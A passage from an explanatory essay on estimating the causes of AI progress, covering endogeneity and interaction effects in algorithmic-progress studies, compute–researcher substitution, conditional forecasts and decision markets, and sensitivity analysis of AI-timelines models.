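Whitfill proved which way the result will be wrong. If labs with better methods use more text, the analyst underestimates algorithmic progress, and if they use less, the analyst overestimates it. The proof assumes that datasets grew over time, that more text helps, that methods improved, and that any negative relationship between text and methods isn't too strong. It also gives the size of the error in a large sample:

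error = −(p + t) × c / (v + c)

In this formula, p is the true rate of progress, t is the yearly growth of ln(D), v is the variance of ln(D) around its trend, and c is the covariance between ln(D) and ε.

Suppose p is 0.5, t is 1 and v is 1. If c is 0.25, the error is −1.5 × 0.25/1.25 = −0.3, and the analyst estimates progress of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If c is −0.25, the error is +0.5 and the estimate is 1.0. Collinearity makes the error larger, because v is small when datasets closely follow the calendar. If c is 0.25 and v is 0.5, the estimate falls to zero.

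It isn't obvious whether c is positive or negative. Whitfill points out that the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, since both depend on good engineering. But a company with much better methods than its rivals may be able to release the leading model without collecting as much text.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of correlations, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45 per cent a year. The standard method estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between text and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much variation in methods between labs he assumed.

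He also offers a hint about the direction. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study put it at about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is s/β, using the experimental value would make the estimated rate about nine times slower, and the text needed would halve every 7.1 years instead of every 0.77. Whitfill acknowledges that this is weak evidence of endogeneity, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

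The most reliable remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns how much compute or which algorithm each team gets, so that good and bad methods get the same compute on average. If such an experiment isn't possible, an analyst can look for an *instrument*, something that changes compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of a lab's methods and affects the outcome only through compute.

Suppose a port strike delays some labs' chips, and which labs it affects is a matter of luck. The delayed labs train with about a third as much compute as the others, a difference of 0.5 in log₁₀, and their models score 8 points lower. The effect of a tenfold rise in compute is then 8/0.5 = 16 points. We don't need to know how good each lab's methods were, because the strike hit labs regardless of their methods. The calculation would fail if the chip supplier had served its most promising customers first,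 or if the delay also made researchers leave.

Good instruments are hard to find at the frontier. Few companies train the largest models, so even a random delay might happen to hit the best company.

### Methods that help more at larger scale

When the benefit of one input depends on the amount of another, statisticians say the two *interact*. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six colleagues ran experiments to look for interactions. They wanted to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

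The first experiments were *ablations*, which take a modern model, put back one older component at a time, and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. A newer way of representing word order had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) by 1.67, and a change in where the model rescales its internal signals by 1.87. Newer schedules for the speed of learning made almost no difference.

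Together, these factors save less than the product of their separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, but the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For the changes made since the first transformer, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives measured gains of 5.9 and 2.7, respectively.

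Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing the parts one at a time would therefore exaggerate how much each had improved. An ablation measures the but-for effect of one component in today's models, but we can't simply multiply those effects to get the total improvement.

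The changes they tested explain a gain of less than tenfold at small scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a further factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by training both designs at several sizes. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest possible loss on their text, the results were

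transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)  
LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. To find out how many times as much compute the LSTM needs, we call that factor m and set the two losses equal:

86.2 × C^(−0.093) = 39.7 × (m × C)^(−0.067)

Solving this for m shows that it is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold for weaker models to 29-fold for stronger ones. Extrapolating to the compute available in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

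The other improvement that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla showed that model and text should grow about equally. Following the older advice wastes more compute as scale grows, and at 2023 levels the correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute. That figure applies only if developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

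The remaining improvements, which seemed to help equally at every scale, contributed 2.6-fold. Before rounding, the total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculated shares of the logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360), or 88 per cent.

The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights to about 100,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The central estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

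The 88 per cent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed factor of two, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, mentions two studies in which that advantage also grew with compute. Moving the factor to the scale-dependent group would raise the group's share to about 97 per cent.

Statistical studies of existing models had largely missed this. In the 2024 study, formulas in which the effect of scale changed over time fitted almost as well as the one selected. The data on published models were compatible with either view, because few people had trained old designs at large scale or tested new ones at small scale.

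### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

Suppose a new design is three times as efficient as an old one, and this advantage triples whenever compute rises tenfold. A lab adopts the new design and never invents anything again, but uses ten times as much compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over the old design grows from 3 times to 9, 27 and 81, which looks like rapid algorithmic progress, even though a comparison with the new design would show none.

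Gundlach and colleagues made the same calculation for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers, so its growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but only the second predicts the gains for a developer who already uses transformers.

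The rate also depends on the scale of compute. Using an earlier version of these results, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. By this estimate, much of the apparent contribution of algorithms depended on the growth in compute.

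Scale can also affect whether anyone notices an improvement. If researchers can only afford small tests, they will probably overlook a method that is slightly worse than the usual one in a small test but far better in a large one.

### Effects that pass through algorithms

Compute affects capability directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by making possible the experiments that produce better algorithms. Algorithms are a *mediator* here, a variable through which another variable acts. The *direct effect* of compute is its effect with algorithms held fixed, and the *total effect* includes both routes.

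Cunningham and colleagues give a simple rule for combining the routes. We multiply the elasticities along each route and then add up the routes. Suppose that one per cent more compute raises capability by 0.6 per cent directly. It also improves algorithms by 0.5 per cent, and each one per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.6 per cent. The total elasticity is

0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9

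A regression that holds algorithms fixed would estimate the 0.6 but leave out the third of the effect that comes through algorithms. If a lab permanently lost half its compute and its algorithms stayed the same, capability would fall by 34 per cent, because 0.5^0.6 is 0.66. Once the slower progress on algorithms had taken full effect, the loss would be 46 per cent.

Whether to use the direct or the total effect depends on what someone plans to do. The direct effect would be the better guide to a rule that limited the final training run but not experiments. If a chip shortage also cut the number of experiments, the total effect would be more appropriate. A study of the first few months after a shortage would miss most of the indirect effect, because failed or cancelled experiments weaken only later models.

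Holding algorithms fixed can also distort the estimate of compute's direct effect. Suppose talented staff improve both the algorithms and the training run itself, but nobody has measured talent. If a rich lab and a poor lab have equally good algorithms, the poor lab probably has better staff, since it developed them with fewer experiments. Comparing the two labs will therefore understate the benefit of extra compute.

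An analyst can sometimes estimate the elasticities from a company's accounts instead of a regression. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, and doubling every input would double its research effort, each input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. If compute for experiments takes 60 per cent of the budget, one per cent more of it raises research effort by 0.6 per cent. If the lab has misjudged which inputs are useful, the shares reflect its managers' beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

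The growth of compute may also have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further has no effect. A permanent limit on compute would then stop progress.

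But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if labs faced a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The evidence that past algorithms depended on scale is therefore good evidence about how a sudden compute shortage would affect existing methods, but weaker evidence about what researchers would achieve after ten years under a limit.

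### When capability pays for compute

Because capable models bring in money for more compute, a simple comparison between labs will tend to exaggerate what extra compute does.

Feedback also changes the long-run effect of an intervention. Suppose again that one per cent more compute directly raises capability by 0.6 per cent, leaving aside the route through algorithms. Each one per cent rise in capability brings in enough money for 0.5 per cent more compute the next year. If a lab permanently loses one per cent of its compute, its capability is 0.6 per cent lower in the first year and 0.78 per cent lower in the second, because it has also lost some income. The loss eventually approaches

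0.6 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.86 per cent

If a government instead holds the lab's compute exactly one per cent below its former level, the loss stays at 0.6 per cent, because the loop is broken when income no longer determines how much compute the lab has.

Giving each variable a date helps to separate the two directions of causation. Labs order much of their compute more than a year ahead, so we can compare a model's capability with the compute its developer ordered before knowing how good the model would be. But this only partly solves the problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs depend largely on outside investment. Investors may provide the money because they correctly expect a good model, in which case the compute comes before the model but is still a result of its expected capability.

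A second loop runs through research itself, as AI models help to develop better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. In their model, that happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort in the long run, which they put at about 1
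- how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, which is largely unknown
- how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5

The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. This means that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That estimate is probably too high, but even so it implies a gain per point of only 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in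 six months.

This threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Cunningham and colleagues got the figure of 1 by assuming that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year. If efficiency had grown only 2.1-fold a year, as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the figure would be ln(2.1)/ln(3), or 0.68, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 23 per cent.

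### Can researchers replace compute?

The effect of losing compute also depends on whether a lab can make up for it with more or better researchers. Researchers who think carefully might need fewer and smaller experiments. But a promising idea may still fail in a large model, and perhaps the only way to find out is to train one.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that compute and researchers are equally important and that a lab loses half its compute. If σ is 2, it can maintain the same research effort with 67 per cent more researchers. If σ is 1, it needs twice as many. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers would be enough. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are called complements.

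*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. σ is the percentage by which a lab's compute per researcher rises when the cost of researchers relative to compute rises by one per cent. The increase should be large if the lab can easily substitute compute for researchers.

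Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. In this version, the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to full size, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

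The versions disagree because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to the cost of a researcher. A unit of compute became far cheaper, and labs bought much more of it. But models grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second version is about. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, so the assumed ratio was probably far off.

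In Whitfill and Wu's version with raw compute, calculating prices a different way reduced σ from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from above the dividing line to below it. They nevertheless describe their results as similar in every check they tried.

They also worried about endogeneity, since better research methods might raise both researchers' pay and the amount of compute each one can use. They used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, arguing that these affect a lab's mix of inputs only by changing its costs. The results were again far apart, at 2.77 and 0.13, and using an instrument can't settle which input belongs in the formula.

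The long-run history of AI is some evidence that raw compute and researchers are not strong complements. Compute has grown so much faster than research staff that, if they were, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra compute nearly useless, and it hasn't. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments rather than on raw compute, because that number has grown much less.

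The exact value of σ matters even among complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to σ = 0.83. With fixed compute, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up progress on algorithms about 30-fold. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the speedup would be at most twofold. Whether experimental compute would be a bottleneck was still an open question in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left it to future research.

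Labs could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also calls for randomly assigned compute budgets. The teams would have to work fairly separately, because otherwise a team with few chips could copy what a team with more had learned.

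A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the two inputs are equally important and doubling both would double the rate of progress. Doubling the researchers alone would then raise it by 50 per cent if the inputs were perfect substitutes, 41 per cent if σ were 1, 33 per cent if σ were 0.5, and not at all if they were perfect complements. Managers could easily be wrong, but they do regularly choose between more researchers and more compute.

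### Diagnosing the problem

Several of these problems can occur together, and a symptom can have more than one cause. For instance, the slope from an experiment may differ from the slope across published models because of endogeneity, or because the experiment used smaller models.

| Symptom | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The formula fits well, but the estimates for compute and time move in opposite directions when the sample changes | Collinearity | Look for models that break the trend, or take one estimate from an experiment |
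| Compute seems to have a different effect in published models than in experiments that hold the method fixed | Endogeneity | Assign compute at random, or find a change in compute that labs didn't choose |
| An improvement's benefit changes with scale, or separate benefits don't multiply to the combined benefit | Interaction | Test at several scales and in combination, and name the baseline |
| The effect of compute shrinks when the analyst holds algorithms fixed | Mediation | Add up the routes that the planned intervention would affect |
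| High capability is followed by more spending on compute | Feedback | Date the variables, and check whether the intervention would break the loop |

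## Putting the question to the future: conditional forecasts and model runs

Fogel could start from the shipments of 1890 and ask what they would have cost without railroads. Someone who wants to know whether next year's chip controls will slow a rival has no such record to start from. They also can't list all the substitutes in advance, because the developer that fills a gap may be a company that nobody has founded yet. And if the government tightens the controls, nobody will see what the rival would have built under the old ones.

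The best anyone can do is estimate the outcome on both branches beforehand, by judgement or by running a simulation twice with different settings. But it is easy to estimate the wrong quantity.

### Learning of a policy and choosing it

Suppose that a government may tighten its chip controls next year, and we want the chance that a certain rival will catch up with the leading developers by 2029. The rival's secret research is going either fast or slowly. Outside forecasters think these equally likely, but the government has intelligence reports and knows which is true. It is much more likely to act if it is alarmed:

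| Rival's secret research | Chance that the government tightens controls | Chance of catching up if it does | Chance of catching up if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 30% |

In both rows, tighter controls reduce the rival's chance by 20 percentage points.

Suppose an outsider reads that the government has tightened the controls. The outsider should now put the chance that the rival's research is going fast at 80 per cent, up from 50. The rival's chance of catching up is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent. If the government leaves the controls alone, the chance is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 per cent. News of tighter controls should therefore make the outsider think the rival slightly more likely to catch up.

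If the controls were instead an intervention, set for reasons unrelated to the rival's research, they would not be evidence about that research. The chance of catching up would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 per cent with tighter controls and 50 per cent without them.

The 42 and 38 per cent are *conditional probabilities*, written P(catches up | tightened). The 30 and 50 per cent are *interventional probabilities*, written P(catches up | do(tightened)). An investor reacting to the news needs the conditional probabilities. An adviser comparing the two policies needs the interventional ones, and would wrongly conclude from the conditional ones that controls backfire.

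In each row of the table, the two kinds of probability are the same, because the row fixes the only thing that affects both the decision and the outcome. A forecaster can therefore estimate a policy's effect more accurately by including the reason for the policy in the question.

### Asking forecasters in pairs

The simplest way to collect such estimates is a pair of conditional questions:

1. Define the outcome and the deadline so precisely that a stranger could settle the question.
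2. Define the two branches equally precisely, for example as "the government publishes a rule halving the permitted chip performance before 1 July" and "it publishes no such rule".
3. Ask each forecaster for the chance of the outcome in each branch, and for the chance of each branch.
4. Check that the answers are consistent. The average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of the branches, should equal the forecaster's overall estimate. In the example it is 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 38 = 40 per cent.
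5. Ask what else the forecaster imagined to differ between the branches, and then repeat the questions with those things held the same.

The fifth step matters most for policy. A forecaster who reasons that "if they tighten the rules, they must have seen something frightening" is giving a conditional probability. Asking the same person to imagine that a court ruling forced the change, or that officials decided it by drawing lots, should bring the answer closer to an interventional probability.

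### Conditional markets

In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on the same pair of questions. In one market, a contract pays $1 if the rival catches up, but everyone is refunded unless the government tightens the controls. A second market sells the same contract but refunds everyone unless the government leaves the controls alone. Prices of 42 and 38 cents would suggest that traders put the rival's chances of catching up at 42 per cent if the controls are tightened and 38 per cent if they are left alone. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise decision-makers, and he later called their use in government *futarchy*.

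The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices are conditional probabilities, so they measure correlation. One example is a market in Tesla's share price that counts only if the board dismisses Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard that the board's chair hates Musk and would wreck the company to hurt him. Musk's dismissal would make that rumour more credible, so the contract would trade low even though the dismissal itself would raise the share price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015, with an imagined scenario in which Kim Jong-Un's survival as leader of North Korea affected both an American election and the risk of nuclear attack.

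Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the government promised to do whatever the market favoured, so that only the prices could affect the decision. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance that it always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin.

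Coin A is the better choice, but suppose traders will learn before the market closes whether coin B is the heads coin or the tails coin. Someone who buys a coin B contract for 90 cents makes 10 cents if coin B is the heads coin. If it is the tails coin, the contract's price collapses, the organisers flip coin A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. The contract is therefore worth buying at any price below $1. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although the prices were right by the time the market closed.

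In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the time of the decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about later news. If the right time to decide is uncertain, he would hold a fresh market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

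These remedies suit a company choosing between two products better than a government choosing export controls. The officials whose information causes the bias have read secret reports on a rival, and they are unlikely to get permission to bet on what they read.

Traders can also manipulate the forecasts, a problem that *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) traces to work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a government always picks the policy with the best forecast, and the market rewards traders for improving its forecasts. The market gives policy A a 60 per cent chance of success, which is correct, and policy B 20 per cent, although its true chance is 50. A trader who corrects B's forecast to 50 per cent earns nothing, because the government still picks A and cancels B's market. If she raises it to 61 per cent instead, the government picks B, the worse policy, and she expects to make money because 61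 is closer than 20 to the true 50 per cent.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a fix for both problems. The decision-maker chooses a policy at random. The odds can strongly favour the policy with the best forecast, but every policy must have some chance. The organisers then divide each trader's gain or loss in the chosen policy's market by the probability that the policy had of being chosen. If that probability was one in twenty, they multiply the gains and losses by 20.

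For the coins, say that the higher-priced one has a 95 per cent chance of being the one the organisers flip. When coin B turns out to be the tails coin, they still flip it one time in twenty, and someone who paid 90 cents then loses 20 × 90 cents. That averages out at a loss of 90 cents. When it is the heads coin, the average gain is 10 cents as before. The buyer's expected result is

0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 90 = −31 cents

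so the contract is worth 59 cents, which is the true chance of heads.

With this fix, the decision-maker must sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. A government is unlikely to choose its export controls by lottery, but a lab could easily divide some spare chips among its research teams that way. When choices aren't random, it seems sensible to follow Dynomight's advice and treat conditional prices with the same caution as any other observational statistics.

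### Conditional trees and the value of information

Forecasters also have to decide which events are worth asking about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this that the Forecasting Research Institute tested. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of possible events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. In the test, the final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, but the method would also work for the date of a capability or the size of one country's lead.

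The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of the final outcome. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. For each event, they estimated the chance of the final outcome if it happened. The researchers then turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the final outcome would change if it did or did not happen.

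From these answers the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much someone expects to change their mind after learning the answer. A simple version is the average size of the change. In the chip example, the outsider's overall estimate is 40 per cent. Learning what the government did would move it to 42 or 38 per cent, so that question has a value of only 2 points. Learning whether the rival's research is going fast would move it to 54 or 26 per cent, a value of 14 points.

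An event has a low value if it would barely change anyone's estimate or if, however dramatic, it almost certainly won't happen. To make questions comparable, McCaslin and colleagues expressed the value as a percentage of the maximum possible for any question.

They compared 13 of the new questions from the interviews with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new questions were nine times as informative on average. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The top question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an inadequate response, scored 6.34 per cent, so even the best question would leave nearly all of the uncertainty unresolved.

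A popular question about restrictions on compute scored just 0.13 per cent, but that doesn't show such restrictions would have little effect. The researchers didn't limit the trees to causal links, and in the chip example, learning the government's decision is worth 2 points although the policy itself changes the rival's chances by 20. The forecasters may also have thought restrictions unlikely, or irrelevant to extinction in particular. Only eight people answered, some in a minute or less, so the scores are better for choosing what to study next than for ranking the drivers of AI.

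### Models of AI progress

A simulation makes interventions easy. A modeller who halves the compute in a set of equations and runs them again gets an interventional answer, because the drop in compute isn't used as evidence about what caused it. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the equations describe AI development.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links AI to the whole economy in a loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. This lets AI automate a larger share of the tasks people do for a living, which raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested. Users can change the inputs on a website and see the results. Epoch AI calls these results conditional forecasts because they depend on the model's assumptions, and doesn't present them as its own predictions.

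Some of GATE's inputs are extremely uncertain. The default for the effective compute needed to train a system that could automate every task is 10^36.5 operations, within a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Trying different values shows how much they affect the results, but can't correct the model's structure. GATE has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, and no separate companies, so changing its inputs can't show what happens when one developer loses its chips or holds back an AI model.

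Other models focus on when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with a trend in *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model then adjusts the trend for changes in compute and staff and for the help AI gives researchers. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

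That model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI systems, gets by with eight. Its main equation is

speed of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and S is the efficiency of the software so far. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute help, and the higher β is, the faster further improvements become harder to find. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f. People work only on the rest, so when f reaches 0.99, each remaining task has a hundred times as many people on it as it would without AI. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, and another parameter determines how slowly it rises.

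### Ranking the inputs

METR tested how much each input mattered by varying it across its range while drawing the others at random. The two that mattered most were β and how slowly greater efficiency turns into more automation. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the median date of 99 per cent automation to 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model.

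METR points out that changing one input to the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last. METR thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the input's value.

Changing one input at a time is easy to understand, but the result can depend on the values of the other inputs. For example, an outcome might require two switches to be on. Flipping either one alone does nothing if both start off, so neither seems to matter, but each seems decisive if both start on. METR's random draws reduce this problem because they average over many starting points.

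A *Sobol index* handles it differently. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome, measured as variance, that would disappear on average if we learned the true value of one input:

index = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input) / (total variance)

If each switch has an independent 50 per cent chance of being on, the outcome has a probability of 1/4 and a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If we learn that the first switch is off, we know the outcome won't happen, and the variance is zero. If we learn that it is on, the outcome has an even chance, and the variance is 1/4. The average of these two variances is 1/8, so the first switch's index is 1 − (1/8)/(3/16) = 1/3. The second switch also has an index of 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, because it disappears only when we learn the state of both switches.

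In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli uses these indices to study whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. In his model, this requires AI to get more efficient fast enough at the research tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks it can't do to shrink fast enough. He drew six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates.

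The rate of efficiency progress had an index of 45 per cent and the growth of research staff had one of 11 per cent. None of the other four inputs exceeded 2 per cent. Learning every input except efficiency would remove 24 per cent of the uncertainty, so the remaining 31 per cent comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs. The acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

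The growth of time horizons had an index of about zero, even though one of the two conditions depends on it directly. It scored low because that condition usually held anyway, and because its assumed range was narrow, at 1.57 to 2.36. The range for efficiency progress was 0.42 to 2.02, nearly a fivefold difference. Researchers can therefore use the indices to decide what to measure next, as Tadepalli does. But policymakers can't use them, or the shares of variation between past models, to work out which input would have the largest effect if someone changed it.

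Suppose that a tenfold rise in compute always adds 20 points to a model's score, and that algorithms add an independent amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. If compute has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a log₁₀ scale, it contributes a standard deviation of 2 points to the score. The variances are then 4 for compute and 16 for algorithms, so compute has an index of 20 per cent. If a possible export ban raises the standard deviation of compute to 0.4, its contribution rises to 8 points. The variances become 64 and 16, and the index for compute rises to 80 per cent, although a tenfold rise in compute still adds 20 points.

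A ranking gives no importance to an input that has no range of values. METR's model has one fixed path for compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and Tadepalli holds physical compute constant, so neither ranking is evidence about how much access to chips matters. Getting that evidence would require running METR's model again with a lower path for compute and deciding what happens to the other inputs.

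Those other inputs might well change too. When inputs are correlated, moving one alone can produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a lab with enormous compute and hardly any researchers. Correlation causes a different problem for Sobol indices, because learning the value of one input also tells us something about the others. If compute and algorithms each contribute a standard deviation of 4 points and have a correlation of 0.5, each has an index of 75 per cent (for normally distributed inputs), and the two add up to 150 per cent. An input with no effect on the result can score 25 per cent if it has a correlation of 0.5 with the input that fully determines the result.

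METR and Tadepalli both sampled their inputs independently. Tadepalli justifies this by saying his data came from unrelated sources, but quantities from unrelated sources can still be related. In his model, research produces efficiency, so fast growth in one should usually accompany fast growth in the other. An analyst can account for this by sampling related inputs jointly and reporting one index for the group.

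### Keeping score

Once the government has decided, the forecast for the branch that occurred can be scored, and the other forecast becomes void. A common penalty is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If the government tightens the controls and the rival fails to catch up, a forecast of 30 per cent for that branch scores 0.3² = 0.09.

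We therefore can't tell from the score how much the controls mattered. A forecaster who said 30 per cent with controls and 50 per cent without gets the same score as one who said 30 per cent either way.

A correct interventional forecast can also score worse than an incorrect one. In the chip example, the correct forecast is a 30 per cent chance that the rival catches up if controls are tightened. But governments in that position tighten controls mostly when they are alarmed, so over many cases in which they do, the rival catches up 42 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always says 42 per cent has an average penalty of 0.244, while one who always says 30 per cent has 0.258. A fairer method is to collect a forecast for each row of the table, such as "50 per cent if the rival's research is going fast", and score only the forecast for the row that turns out to be true. This works only if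 the facts about the rival eventually become known.

Forecasters should also write down in advance how they expect a policy to work, and what should happen along the way. Someone who thinks chip controls will delay a rival might predict that fewer chips will reach its data centres within six months, that it will run fewer large experiments within a year, and that its next model will then be late. If the model is late but the chips kept arriving, the forecast was right by luck. Forecasters can also use the early signs to correct their views before the final outcome.

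Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions on a public forecasting site, with an end date of 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a quicker test, checking from 2030 onwards whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.

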